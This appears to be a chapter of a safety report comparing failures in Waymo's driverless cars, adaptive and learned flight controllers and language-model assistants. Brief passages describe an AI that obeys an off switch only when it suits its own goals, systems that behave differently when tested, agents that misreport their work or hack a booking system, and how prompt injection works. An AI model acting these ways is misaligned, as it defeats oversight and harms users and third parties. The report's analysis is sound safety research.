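Driving is arguably a single task, but its conditions vary widely, and Waymo's own figures suggest that its driverless taxis handle them well. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports Waymo's claims of 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer accidents with pedestrians. The last figure roughly matches Waymo's claim of "twelve times fewer" pedestrian injury crashes in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), since a 92% reduction leaves about one crash in twelve.

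In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them anyway. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation that October. It said that other incidents like the one it had examined were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

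Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included features that keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car on. Testing the older features with the older prediction method could not have revealed this fault, because it arose only when those features were combined with the new method.

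All 3,067 cars in the recall had the defect. A software release gives every car the same mistake within weeks, whereas one human driver's misunderstanding of the rule about school buses does not spread to other drivers. Waymo knew of 12 citations for breaking this rule between 25 September and 14 November. The fleet drove about two million miles a week, or 14 million miles in that time, so it received roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. The true rate of violations was probably higher, because police can only issue a citation if someone records the violation. Most people never drive a million miles, so a human driver with a fault this rare might never show it.

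Shared faults also undermine a standard safety-engineering argument for redundancy. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two redundant components that fail independently. If each fails once in 1,000 uses, both fail together only once in a million. Two cars with the same software do not fail independently. If the first wrongly passes a stopped bus, the one behind it may well do the same.

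Having the same software in every car makes repairs fast. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November, before the formal recall in December. The company reported no collisions from the fault. It believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district reported five further incidents in November, after Waymo had told it about the updates. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that Austin had counted 23 violations and Atlanta nine by late January 2026.

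The later incidents did not all have the same cause. In one, on 12 January 2026, the software stopped a Waymo car correctly but a human check failed. Federal accident investigators describe it in a preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, a person in Michigan, wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

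On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. NHTSA has yet to determine what caused the later incidents, and doing so is one of the inquiry's stated purposes, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

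The violations are consistent with Waymo's crash record, which is an average over all driving. Stopped school buses are a tiny part of that driving, and an illegal pass does not count as a crash if the car hits nobody. A good overall record therefore could not have reassured the Austin school district.

### How narrow and general systems can be evaluated

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that narrow systems allow kinds of evaluation that general-purpose systems do not. A lender, for example, can set aside past loans with known outcomes, run its credit-scoring model on them and count the errors. This evaluation is targeted because the model has one defined purpose, well-scoped because the evaluators know what kinds of input the model will receive, and reproducible because someone else using the same data and measure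 should get the same result.

A general-purpose model has no such defined purpose, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, usually with questions that may not resemble its actual uses. Its behaviour also varies with how people word their requests and whether a company has fine-tuned it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues conclude that tests of the model alone cannot show what harm it will do in a particular application.

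They treat a narrow system as one that predicts an outcome, almost always after training on labelled examples. CoinRun agents, KataGo and driverless cars are also narrow, but they take a series of actions, each of which affects what they encounter next. Some of the three advantages hold better than others for these systems.

Evaluation of a flexible narrow system can still be targeted because people agree on what it should do. KataGo should win, and a car should wait for a school bus. Measuring the right thing takes more care than it does for a credit model, as the 59% score in CoinRun shows. A driving system also has several aims that can conflict, such as when Waymo's cars were supposed both to wait for buses and to keep out of their way.

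As systems become more flexible, the scope of their evaluations suffers most. The rules of Go define every legal position, so an evaluation of a Go system is in one sense as well scoped as it could be, but there are about 10¹⁷² possible positions and testers can only sample them. For driving, nobody can even list all the situations a car might meet. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a car that drives a million miles without a failure. That result gives only limited confidence that the car fails less than once per million miles, because a car that fails at random once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of completing the test without a failure. Testers need about three million miles without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is lower. The estimate also applies only while conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that human drivers might become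 more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them, which would make the earlier test results much less informative.

How reproducible a result is depends on where the system's flexibility comes from. Other people confirmed the attacks on KataGo because they could run the same frozen network. Evaluators testing a system that adapts from memory have to reproduce its recent history as well as the current input. If the system adjusts its parameters during operation, they need a copy of its current parameters, and the result may not apply to another unit or to the same unit a month later. Waymo's updates cause a milder version of this problem because each release is in effect a new system.

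Flexible narrow systems therefore lose part of the advantage that Wang, Selbst and colleagues describe, but they keep an important part, a clear criterion of failure. A lost game of Go is unambiguous, so researchers could train attackers automatically and report exact win rates. Most requests to a chatbot have no such criterion. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a system might recognise a test and behave differently during it, but nothing in the CoinRun, Go or Waymo cases suggests that this happened.

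### Whether varied training removes the failures

People who expect flexible systems to be safer can reply that the varied training that makes a system flexible also removes its failures. The CoinRun results support this. Besides the 2% result, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later went for coins anywhere in the level. They learned to pursue the coin without seeing every position during training.

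But in both experiments the researchers already knew that they should vary the coin's position. CoinRun's levels had always differed in layout and obstacles, but that variety did not teach the agents about the coin. In a maze game with cheese as the target, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in one corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though location was no longer reliable.

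Automated methods can do some of the searching for what to vary. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, which selects training environments and opponents together to expose an agent's weaknesses, and MADRID, which looks for situations in which an already trained agent fails. For Go, Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a program fully robust. Building the collection takes much more computation. In their nine rounds, the attacks used 18 times as much as the defences.

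Another option is to let the system keep learning after release, so that nobody has to foresee what kind of variety its training should include. *CoinRun* (2023) tested an agent that kept learning in the altered levels without any reward, and reports that the agent generalised to the correct goal. Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating a Go program while attackers are probing it. But the system in use would then differ from the one that testers approved, and they would have to keep testing it for as long as it learns.

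## Flight controllers, from fixed rules to adaptive and learned control

Aviation has the longest record of controllers that keep changing after engineers have approved them. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) traces adaptive control to work on autopilots in the 1950s. Aircraft had begun to fly so high and so fast that one fixed set of controller settings no longer suited a whole flight.

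### How a controller adjusts its own gain

A feedback loop measures what the aircraft is doing, compares that with the pilot's or autopilot's command, and moves a control surface to reduce the difference. In the simplest loop, the size of the movement is the difference multiplied by a constant called the gain. If the nose should point 5 degrees above the horizon but points only 3 degrees above it, a loop with a gain of 2 deflects the elevator, a movable surface on the tail, by 4 degrees. The loop repeats these steps many times a second.

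A low gain makes the aircraft sluggish, and a high gain can make it oscillate. Sensors and hydraulics respond with a short delay, so a strong correction is still acting after the nose has reached the right angle. The best gain also depends on speed and air density. One degree of elevator pitches the aircraft sharply at high speed in dense air but does almost nothing near the edge of space. Engineers can work out a table of gains for each speed and altitude in advance, but only if they know the aircraft's aerodynamics well. An adaptive controller finds the gain during the flight.

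One early method, the MIT rule, starts from a reference model, which is a short calculation of how an ideal aircraft would respond to the pilot. The controller then changes its gain according to

dθ/dt = −γ e (∂e/∂θ).

Here θ is the gain and dθ/dt is how fast it changes. The error e is the aircraft's actual response minus the reference model's response, and ∂e/∂θ is how much the error changes when the gain does. The positive number γ sets the speed of adaptation. The rule moves the gain in the direction that reduces the squared error, much as a training algorithm adjusts a neural network's weights, but it does so while the aircraft is flying.

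Suppose an aircraft's roll rate is bθr, where r is the movement of the stick and b is how effective the control surfaces are. The reference model requires a roll rate equal to r. With b = 1 and θ = 1, the error is zero. Then damage halves b. For r = 1 the aircraft now rolls at only 0.5, so e = −0.5 and ∂e/∂θ = br = 0.5, which makes dθ/dt equal to 0.25γ. The gain rises until it reaches 2 and the aircraft responds as it did before the damage. (A real controller does not have the true value of b, so engineers substitute an estimate.)

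### Gains that drift until the aircraft is unstable

The MIT rule reduces the error but does not guarantee that the aircraft stays stable while the gain changes. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers developed adaptive laws with proofs of stability. The proofs assumed that the equations describing the aircraft had the right form and that only the numbers in them were unknown. Real aircraft also have flexible structures, slack in their linkages and slow actuators. Engineers call such effects "unmodelled dynamics" when the equations leave them out.

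*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs et al., 1985) showed that small omissions from the model could make these controllers unstable. The modelled part of its best-known example is dy/dt = −y + 2u, where y is the output and u is the control input. If the controller applies u = −ky, the equation becomes dy/dt = −(1 + 2k)y. A higher gain k only makes a disturbance die away faster, so the model gives no reason to limit k.

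They then added a fast component that delays the response by roughly an eighth of a second. The behaviour of the full loop now depends on the roots of

s³ + 31s² + 259s + (229 + 458k) = 0.

By a standard test, the loop is stable only if 31 × 259 is greater than 229 + 458k, so k must stay below about 17. If the error can reach zero, adaptation stops and k may never get that high. But a steady disturbance, or a rapid command that the system cannot follow, leaves a persistent error, and the adaptive law can keep raising k until it passes 17 and the loop becomes unstable, even if every component is working.

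*Adaptive Control* (2024) describes the large research effort that followed to develop control laws that tolerate noise, disturbances and unmodelled dynamics. One remedy, called projection, keeps the gain within a range set in advance. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) proves that projection keeps every signal within finite limits for a certain class of unmodelled dynamics, and calculates the limits for Rohrs's example. To choose the range, though, engineers need to know something about the dynamics they left out of the model, so they give up some of the flexibility that made adaptation attractive.

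### The X-15 accident

NASA and the US Air Force had encountered this problem in a real aircraft two decades earlier. The X-15 was a rocket aircraft that a B-52 bomber released at about 45,000 feet. Of the three X-15s, only the third had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller raised its own gain until the control loop began a small, rapid oscillation, a sign that the loop was close to instability. It then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a set size.

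The design had worked on an earlier aircraft, the F-101. When engineers connected it to a full-size mock-up of the X-15's controls, they found much more slack in the linkages. During a simulated return from high altitude, the gain stayed at its maximum after the air had become dense enough to make that setting unstable, and the pilot's stick shook. Engineers largely cured the shaking by slowing the servos, the small motors that pass on the controller's commands, and changing how the gain was calculated.

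The system then flew 65 times and reached 354,200 feet. For most of a flight, pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain controllers in the other two X-15s, but it was better during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest. In the simulator, engineers changed the aerodynamics so much that nobody could fly the aircraft unaided, but the adaptive system still gave acceptable handling.

The X-15's adaptive controller also made some changes in the aircraft harder for pilots to notice. Lowering the landing gear normally changes an aircraft's balance, which confirms to the pilot that the gear has moved. The controller compensated automatically, and pilots were somewhat uncomfortable about losing this cue. They also generally failed to notice when electronic components broke, partly because the gain adjusted to make up for the loss. A controller that compensates well for faults makes the aircraft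 safer for the moment but gives the pilot less warning of how little margin remains.

The most dangerous weakness of the X-15's controller was how it detected oscillation. Large commands could push the electronics to their limits and mask the rapid signal that the gain calculation depended on, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. The actuators then reached their maximum speed and lagged behind their commands. Because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, using them heavily for pitch could leave no control in roll. NASA reports two flights on which this made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

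On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took off in an X-15 on the adaptive controller's last flight. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) reconstructs what happened. An electrical disturbance at 85,000 feet slightly degraded control. The aircraft's heading began to drift, and at its peak altitude of 266,000 feet it was pointing 15 degrees to the right of its path. The drift continued during the descent until the aircraft was pointing at right angles to its direction of travel, and it entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was upside down and diving. The adaptive controller then began a sustained oscillation that prevented any further recovery, and the X-15 broke up.

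Researchers disagree about how much of this to blame on adaptation. NASA's 1971 report attributes the final loss of control, which came after the spin, to the saturation problem. On this account, the controller prevented Adams from ending an emergency it had not caused. Dydek and colleagues modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. In their simulation, the MH-96 could not cope with this loss but a modern adaptive controller could, and they conclude that all of the X-15 programme's flights would have been safe with present-day methods. That is a broad conclusion to draw from an assumed 80% loss, especially as their simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking before the drift or Adams's recovery from the spin.

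In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) put more weight on how the failures combined. They found that problems with the electrical power, the instruments and the controller all affected Adams's decisions, and criticised the design of the displays. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call the crash the first and only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Few crewed vehicles have had such a system, so the lack of other fatal accidents offers limited reassurance.

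### MCAS, a fixed rule that gained authority

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX could not adapt. The MAX had larger engines in a different position from earlier 737s, and Boeing added MCAS to keep the handling consistent with the older models, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). If a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up and a sensor showed that the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface on the tail.

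Boeing first designed MCAS, which automatically moves the 737 MAX's stabiliser, for tightening turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely fly. It later extended MCAS to low speeds, which are part of every flight. The stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, and the Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that Boeing had raised the limit on each movement from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. AVweb's *Boeing Made MAX MCAS More Aggressive In Late Development* adds that the later version relied mainly on a single angle-of-attack sensor. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by NASA and aviation authorities from ten countries and regions, described a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

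The safety assessment did not keep up with the increase in MCAS's power. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020) reports that Boeing failed to submit certification documents on the increase, according to an investigation by the US Transportation Department's inspector general. FAA flight-test staff knew about the increase, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not. The inspector general's later report, covered in The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, gives a further reason. The FAA relied on manufacturers to say which changes to an old design were significant, and Boeing had not listed MCAS among them. The rule for modified aircraft required a fresh assessment only of what had changed and the areas the change affected. The JATR panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process, which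 did not require anyone to analyse every interaction across the whole aircraft.

The assessment also missed the effect of repeated activation. After MCAS moved the stabiliser, a pilot could move it back with a thumb switch. Releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the sensor still read high. According to the FAA's review, even a brief press had this effect. *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (Satcom Guru, 2019) quotes the JATR finding that Boeing considered several false activations no worse than one because it assumed the crew would fully undo each of them. If a crew undid only 1 degree of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabiliser would be 1.5 degrees out after the first cycle and 4.5 degrees after the third, close to the physical limit of just under 5 degrees that the Seattle Times reported.

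On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. The FAA responded by requiring airlines to update their flight manuals with the procedure for a stabiliser that moves on its own. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed with 157 on board. In both cases MCAS acted on a false angle-of-attack reading. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames a chain of errors, including technical flaws, wrong assumptions about pilots and management failures at both Boeing and the FAA.

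MCAS was dangerous far more because of its authority than because of its intelligence. Authority here means how far a system can move the aircraft and how hard it is to overrule. If MCAS had been limited to 0.6 degrees and a single activation, pilots could have handled the same broken sensor much more easily. Boeing's repairs kept MCAS as a fixed rule but reduced its authority. According to Boeing's *737 MAX Software Updates*, MCAS now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more, acts once per event, and can never move the stabiliser further than the crew can counteract by pulling back on the control column.

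Intelligence still matters, because a more capable system might have rejected the false reading by comparing it with airspeed, altitude and the other sensor. But engineers who trusted such a system more would probably have been tempted to give it more authority. The harm from its remaining mistakes would then have depended on whether they reassessed that authority.

### Neural networks in flight

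In the 2000s, NASA returned to adaptation with neural networks. Its Intelligent Flight Control System flew on a modified F-15, where a network adjusted its weights in flight and added corrections to the output of a more conventional controller. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System Project with Adaptation to a Simulated Stabilator Failure* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports tests in which software simulated a jammed tail surface while pilots flew in formation. The network generally improved the pitch response, but in roll it introduced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's movements amplify each other. The pilot is also part of the control loop and adapts at the same time as the network.

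The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to imitate other aircraft. Developers trained AI agents by reinforcement learning in simulators and then loaded them onto the aircraft. According to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the agents first flew it in December 2022 and flew mock dogfights against a human pilot in an F-16 in September 2023. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent but did not need to during the dogfights. Over 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. An agent like this can be trained on a flawed reward or learn the wrong goal, but its weights stay the same in flight, so engineers can replay the conditions of a failure on the same agent.

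Military aircraft have since gone further. In May and June 2025, the manufacturer Saab and the software company Helsing flew a Gripen E fighter with an AI agent that handled simulated combat beyond visual range, again with a safety pilot. Such flights show that learned control works, but not how often it would fail without a safety pilot. Civil aviation is more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025, and regulators in 2026 are still deciding what evidence they will accept.

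### Why test flights cannot supply the evidence

For a large airliner, the usual target is that any failure condition that would be catastrophic should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The calculation is the same one that requires three million failure-free miles of a driverless car. At a constant failure rate λ, the probability of flying T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), and 95% confidence requires this to be no more than 0.05. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives

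T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ.

For a failure rate λ of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the required test time T is about three billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years to log that many, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The X-15's adaptive controller had flown 64 times before its last flight, or about 13 hours at the average duration. Even with no failures, that record would have shown only that the controller failed less than once every four hours or so.

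Butler and Finelli made this argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Aviation avoids this problem for conventional software by examining how engineers produced it. The engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and check that tests have exercised the code. This does not work well for a neural network, because no particular weight corresponds to a requirement such as "do not turn towards the other aircraft".

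### Proofs, monitors and frozen networks

Engineers can sometimes prove what a small frozen network will do. The best-known example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers had stored the right advice for each situation in a very large table, and researchers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in a fraction of the memory. The networks use the positions and speeds of the two aircraft to choose among five pieces of advice: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn left or right.

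Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built Reluplex, a program that checks these networks. Each network has 300 internal units, and each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once we specify which units have positive inputs, the network reduces to linear equations that a computer can solve exactly. There are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to try, so Reluplex considers a unit's two cases separately only when it cannot proceed otherwise. A completed check either proves that no input in a given range breaks a rule or finds one that does. Reluplex proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left. It also found an input that broke another rule, and some checks ran out of time.

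A proof of this kind covers every input in the range, which sampling cannot do. But it covers only the rules someone has written down, and it assumes the inputs are accurate. In both crashes, MCAS moved the stabiliser because its sensor wrongly read high, so it would probably have passed a proof that it moves the stabiliser whenever the sensor reads high.

Run-time monitors require less knowledge of the network. The complex controller flies the aircraft while a much simpler program checks whether it is about to leave a safe region. If so, a simple backup controller takes over. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch between them. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system protects human pilots in the same way. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up at the last moment,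 then returns control to the pilot.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover the aircraft. Once the X-15 was diving at nearly five times the speed of sound, a simpler controller might have had very little time to recover. But a monitor that intervenes too readily takes control from a pilot or controller that was doing well. Like MCAS, a monitor also needs authority over the aircraft and accurate sensors, so what it does when its readings are false needs the same scrutiny.

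Proofs and monitors do not make learning in flight easy to certify. A proof about one set of weights does not cover the next set. A monitor can contain a changing controller, but engineers would still need to know how often it will have to intervene. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning therefore covers only models that finish training before approval, and leaves learning during operation out of scope. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and starts with learned AI. Neither document permanently rules out adaptation, but for now developers who want approval have good reason to freeze the network and release improvements as new versions.

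### Analysing the whole control loop

Analyzing components one by one reveals little about an accident in which the components work. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part and what feedback the controllers receive. Next, they look for four kinds of unsafe control action and work out how each could come about. The two aviation cases include examples of all four kinds.

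| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The X-15's controller failed to lower its gain when large commands masked the oscillation |
| Given when not needed | MCAS pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading |
| Given at the wrong time | The X-15's actuators lagged behind the commands they received |
| Continued for the wrong length of time | MCAS repeated its command after the pilot had corrected it |

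Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply the method to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They count it as a loss of control whenever a system leaves its safety limits. This is much broader than the definition used elsewhere in this report, which also requires that people have no clear way to regain control. They consider a simple arrangement in which people supervise an AI system already in operation, and ask how the people, the AI system, the sensors and the actuators could each contribute to a loss of control.

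In one of their scenarios, an AI system has different goals from those its designers intended, and it complies with an off switch only when doing so does not interfere with its own goals. In STPA terms, the control action is missing or lasts for the wrong length of time, and one cause is that the supervisors misunderstand the system. The researchers expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to deal with, because AI can act much faster than the people supervising it.

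Putting a deceptive AI system and a faulty stabiliser into the same scheme is useful because it makes analysts ask about feedback and authority in both. Barrett and colleagues did not compare STPA with other methods. They say no method can guarantee to find every hazard, and they leave open whether theirs applies to AGI. Their analysis also excludes cases where AI is itself the automated controller, as in a learned autopilot. STPA can handle such cases, but someone would have to analyse them separately.

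### Which failures changed and which stayed local

Adaptation changed what triggers a failure. A fixed-gain controller can also be badly designed, but its gain stays the same throughout a flight. The X-15's gain depended on what the pilot and the aircraft had just done, so a command that was harmless at one moment could cause a loss of control at another. Adaptation also made faults harder to notice, because the controller compensated for them until they became too large for it to correct.

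In both cases, the harm was limited to aircraft that carried the faulty system. The MH-96 could command only the X-15's controls, and its failure could not spread to the other two X-15s, which had different controllers. MCAS put more aircraft at risk only because Boeing had installed it across a fleet. Authorities could stop it by grounding those aircraft, as the FAA did in the United States on 13 March 2019, but by then 346 people had died.

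MCAS repeatedly overrode pilots' corrections because it reset and then activated again after a five-second delay. This looks like one of the behaviours people fear from advanced AI, but MCAS had no goal of staying in control and could do nothing to prevent the grounding. The difference hardly mattered to the pilots, because the nose went down either way, but it meant that the remedy was to limit one function's movements and give it a second sensor.

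The public record of learned controllers is too short to show whether their failures will stay as contained as those of earlier controllers. An agent that flies a fighter can reach a bad outcome in many more ways than MCAS could, but it still acts only through the aircraft's controls and whatever weapons or data links its operators connect. Adding a data link to other aircraft could widen the harm from a failure more than improving the agent's flying would.

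## Virtual assistants, from fixed commands to agents built on language models

A virtual assistant can be given new things to control, whereas a flight controller moves the same few surfaces however much it improves. Since Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011 and Amazon launched Alexa in 2014, companies have changed how their assistants interpret requests, what they can access and how often they check with their owners before acting. These changes mostly happened together, so it is hard to tell which made assistants riskier.

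MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*, a guide to Apple's newest assistant, gives "Move my 2pm meeting to Thursday" as an example of a request. A user might also add "and tell everyone who's coming".

### The request in an early assistant

An early assistant handles every request through the same series of steps. A small program on the device waits for a wake word such as "Alexa" and then starts recording. Speech recognition turns the recording into text. A classifier then picks the most likely match from a list of intents, which are the kinds of request that programmers have prepared for. For "Move my 2pm to Thursday", it might pick "reschedule event". Each intent has slots, which are blanks the assistant must fill before it can act. In this request, "2pm" identifies the event and "Thursday" gives the new day, but the new time is missing, so the assistant asks for it. It then runs a fixed piece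 of code that changes the calendar entry.

Messaging the attendees is a separate intent. Unless a programmer has joined the two, the assistant ignores the second half of the sentence or says it can't help.

Every step can fail. The recogniser might wrongly transcribe the day as "Tuesday", the classifier might create a new meeting instead of moving the old one, or the slot might contain the wrong 2pm event. If four steps each work 95% of the time and fail independently, all four work only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Such errors are frequent but usually small and obvious. Even when the classifier is wrong, it can only choose from the actions on its list.

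### How early assistants failed

In May 2018, a family in Portland, Oregon, learned that their Amazon Echo, a speaker that runs Alexa, had recorded a conversation in their home and sent it to one of the husband's employees. According to Amazon, the speaker mistook a word in the background for "Alexa" and then mistook part of the conversation for a request to send a message. It asked aloud who should receive the message and matched what it heard next to a name in the contact list. When it asked for confirmation, it mistook more of the conversation for "right".

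Amazon had included a confirmation step, but it failed because the answer came through the same microphone and recogniser that had already misheard the family three times. The check and the system it checked could therefore fail together, like two driverless cars running the same software. The harm was one embarrassing message to one person. If the assistant had misheard the family as asking to transfer money, the same errors would have harmed them more, although the assistant would have been no more intelligent.

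In the other well-known failure, Alexa recognized the request correctly but gave a dangerous answer. In December 2021, a ten-year-old girl asked an Echo for a challenge, and Alexa suggested touching a penny to live electrical prongs. Her mother was in the room and nobody got hurt. Amazon said it had corrected the error.

Alexa had no prepared answer to the girl's request, so it searched the web and read out what it found. It could still take only a few actions, but web search let it say almost anything published online, which was more than anyone could have tested in advance. The suggestion could cause harm only if someone acted on it, so a parent nearby was a sufficient safeguard.

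### The request in a language-model assistant

A newer assistant replaces the intents and slots with a language model. Software first assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model can take into account. The context contains the owner's request, the developer's instructions, relevant entries from the calendar or mailbox, and descriptions of the available tools, which are functions such as "search calendar" or "send message". The model writes the name of a tool and the details the tool needs, and ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the context. This repeats until the model writes a final reply.

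Moving the meeting might take five of these calls. The assistant searches the calendar and finds a budget review with six attendees, checks when they are free on Thursday, moves the event, looks up their addresses and sends them a message. Nobody programmed this sequence. If two attendees were away on Thursday, the model could suggest Friday. An early assistant could do that only if a programmer had foreseen the problem.

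The assistant can go wrong while reading, planning, calling a tool or reporting back. It might retrieve last month's budget review, or move the meeting without checking anyone's availability because nobody told it to check. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) identify wrong details, such as the wrong recipient or account, as the most common failure in carrying out actions. An early assistant could also pick the wrong recipient, but it couldn't compose the message. A language-model assistant might tell six colleagues that the meeting moved because of the owner's hospital appointment, which it had seen in the calendar. It might also report that everyone has been told, even though one of the messages failed to send.

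Li and colleagues argue that these errors are harder to contain than a chatbot's because the assistant takes actions. A filter can catch a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but it can't stop an email that the assistant has already sent. They cite a 2024 test in which even the safest agent misused its tools 23.9% of the time. The models in that test are long out of date, so the figure is a poor guide to a current assistant's error rate.

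### What assistants could reach by late 2026

Daniel Rausch, who runs Amazon's Alexa business, described an 18-month project that rebuilt the assistant's architecture from the ground up, according to TechRadar's *Enough chit-chat*. The result, Alexa+, runs on language models from Anthropic and Amazon. Amazon's *Introducing Alexa.com, a completely new way to interact with Alexa+* describes an assistant that updates the family calendar, extracts appointments from uploaded emails, makes reservations and unlocks the front door.

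Most complaints about Alexa+ are mundane. Engadget's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* reports slow responses, memory lapses and inconsistent answers that people have to double-check.

Apple also rebuilt its assistant as Siri AI, which it announced in June (Apple, 2026) and released in September. Siri AI searches the user's messages, emails and photos, answers questions about whatever is on the screen and takes actions inside apps. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) considers its language models worse than the competition's and thinks its real advantage is its access to personal data and to the apps people already use. PhoneArena preferred Google's Gemini, which already had access to personal information on some phones, and complained that Siri AI cut out mid-request. An assistant can therefore have deeper access than its rivals but be worse at using it.

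OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, goes further because people run it on their own computers and decide what it may access. It can operate the computer, browse the web and work with other agents. TechRadar warns that careless settings can expose passwords.

Its reported failures are correspondingly worse. *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an agent that fell for phishing messages and compromised user data. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) describes another that reportedly broke into the system and removed someone from a waiting list. The gym incident was far less serious than the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but it affected someone who had never agreed to deal with an agent. Press reports can't show how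 often such failures happen, because people are more likely to post about a dramatic failure than a routine success.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its developer's instructions, its owner's request and a stranger's email as one stretch of text. It is trained to prioritize the developer and the owner, but it cannot reliably treat the stranger's words purely as information. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by hiding instructions in what an assistant reads.

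An early assistant handled the text in a calendar differently. It would read an event title such as "unlock the front door" aloud without acting on it, because only the owner's spoken request went through the classifier. Spoken input was less secure. In April 2017, Burger King broadcast a television advertisement in which an actor spoke Google's wake phrase and asked about a hamburger, and Google's speakers in people's homes began reciting an encyclopaedia entry. Within hours, Google stopped the advertisement from triggering the speakers. The speakers could not distinguish their owners from a television, but a stranger could only trigger requests that were already on the list.

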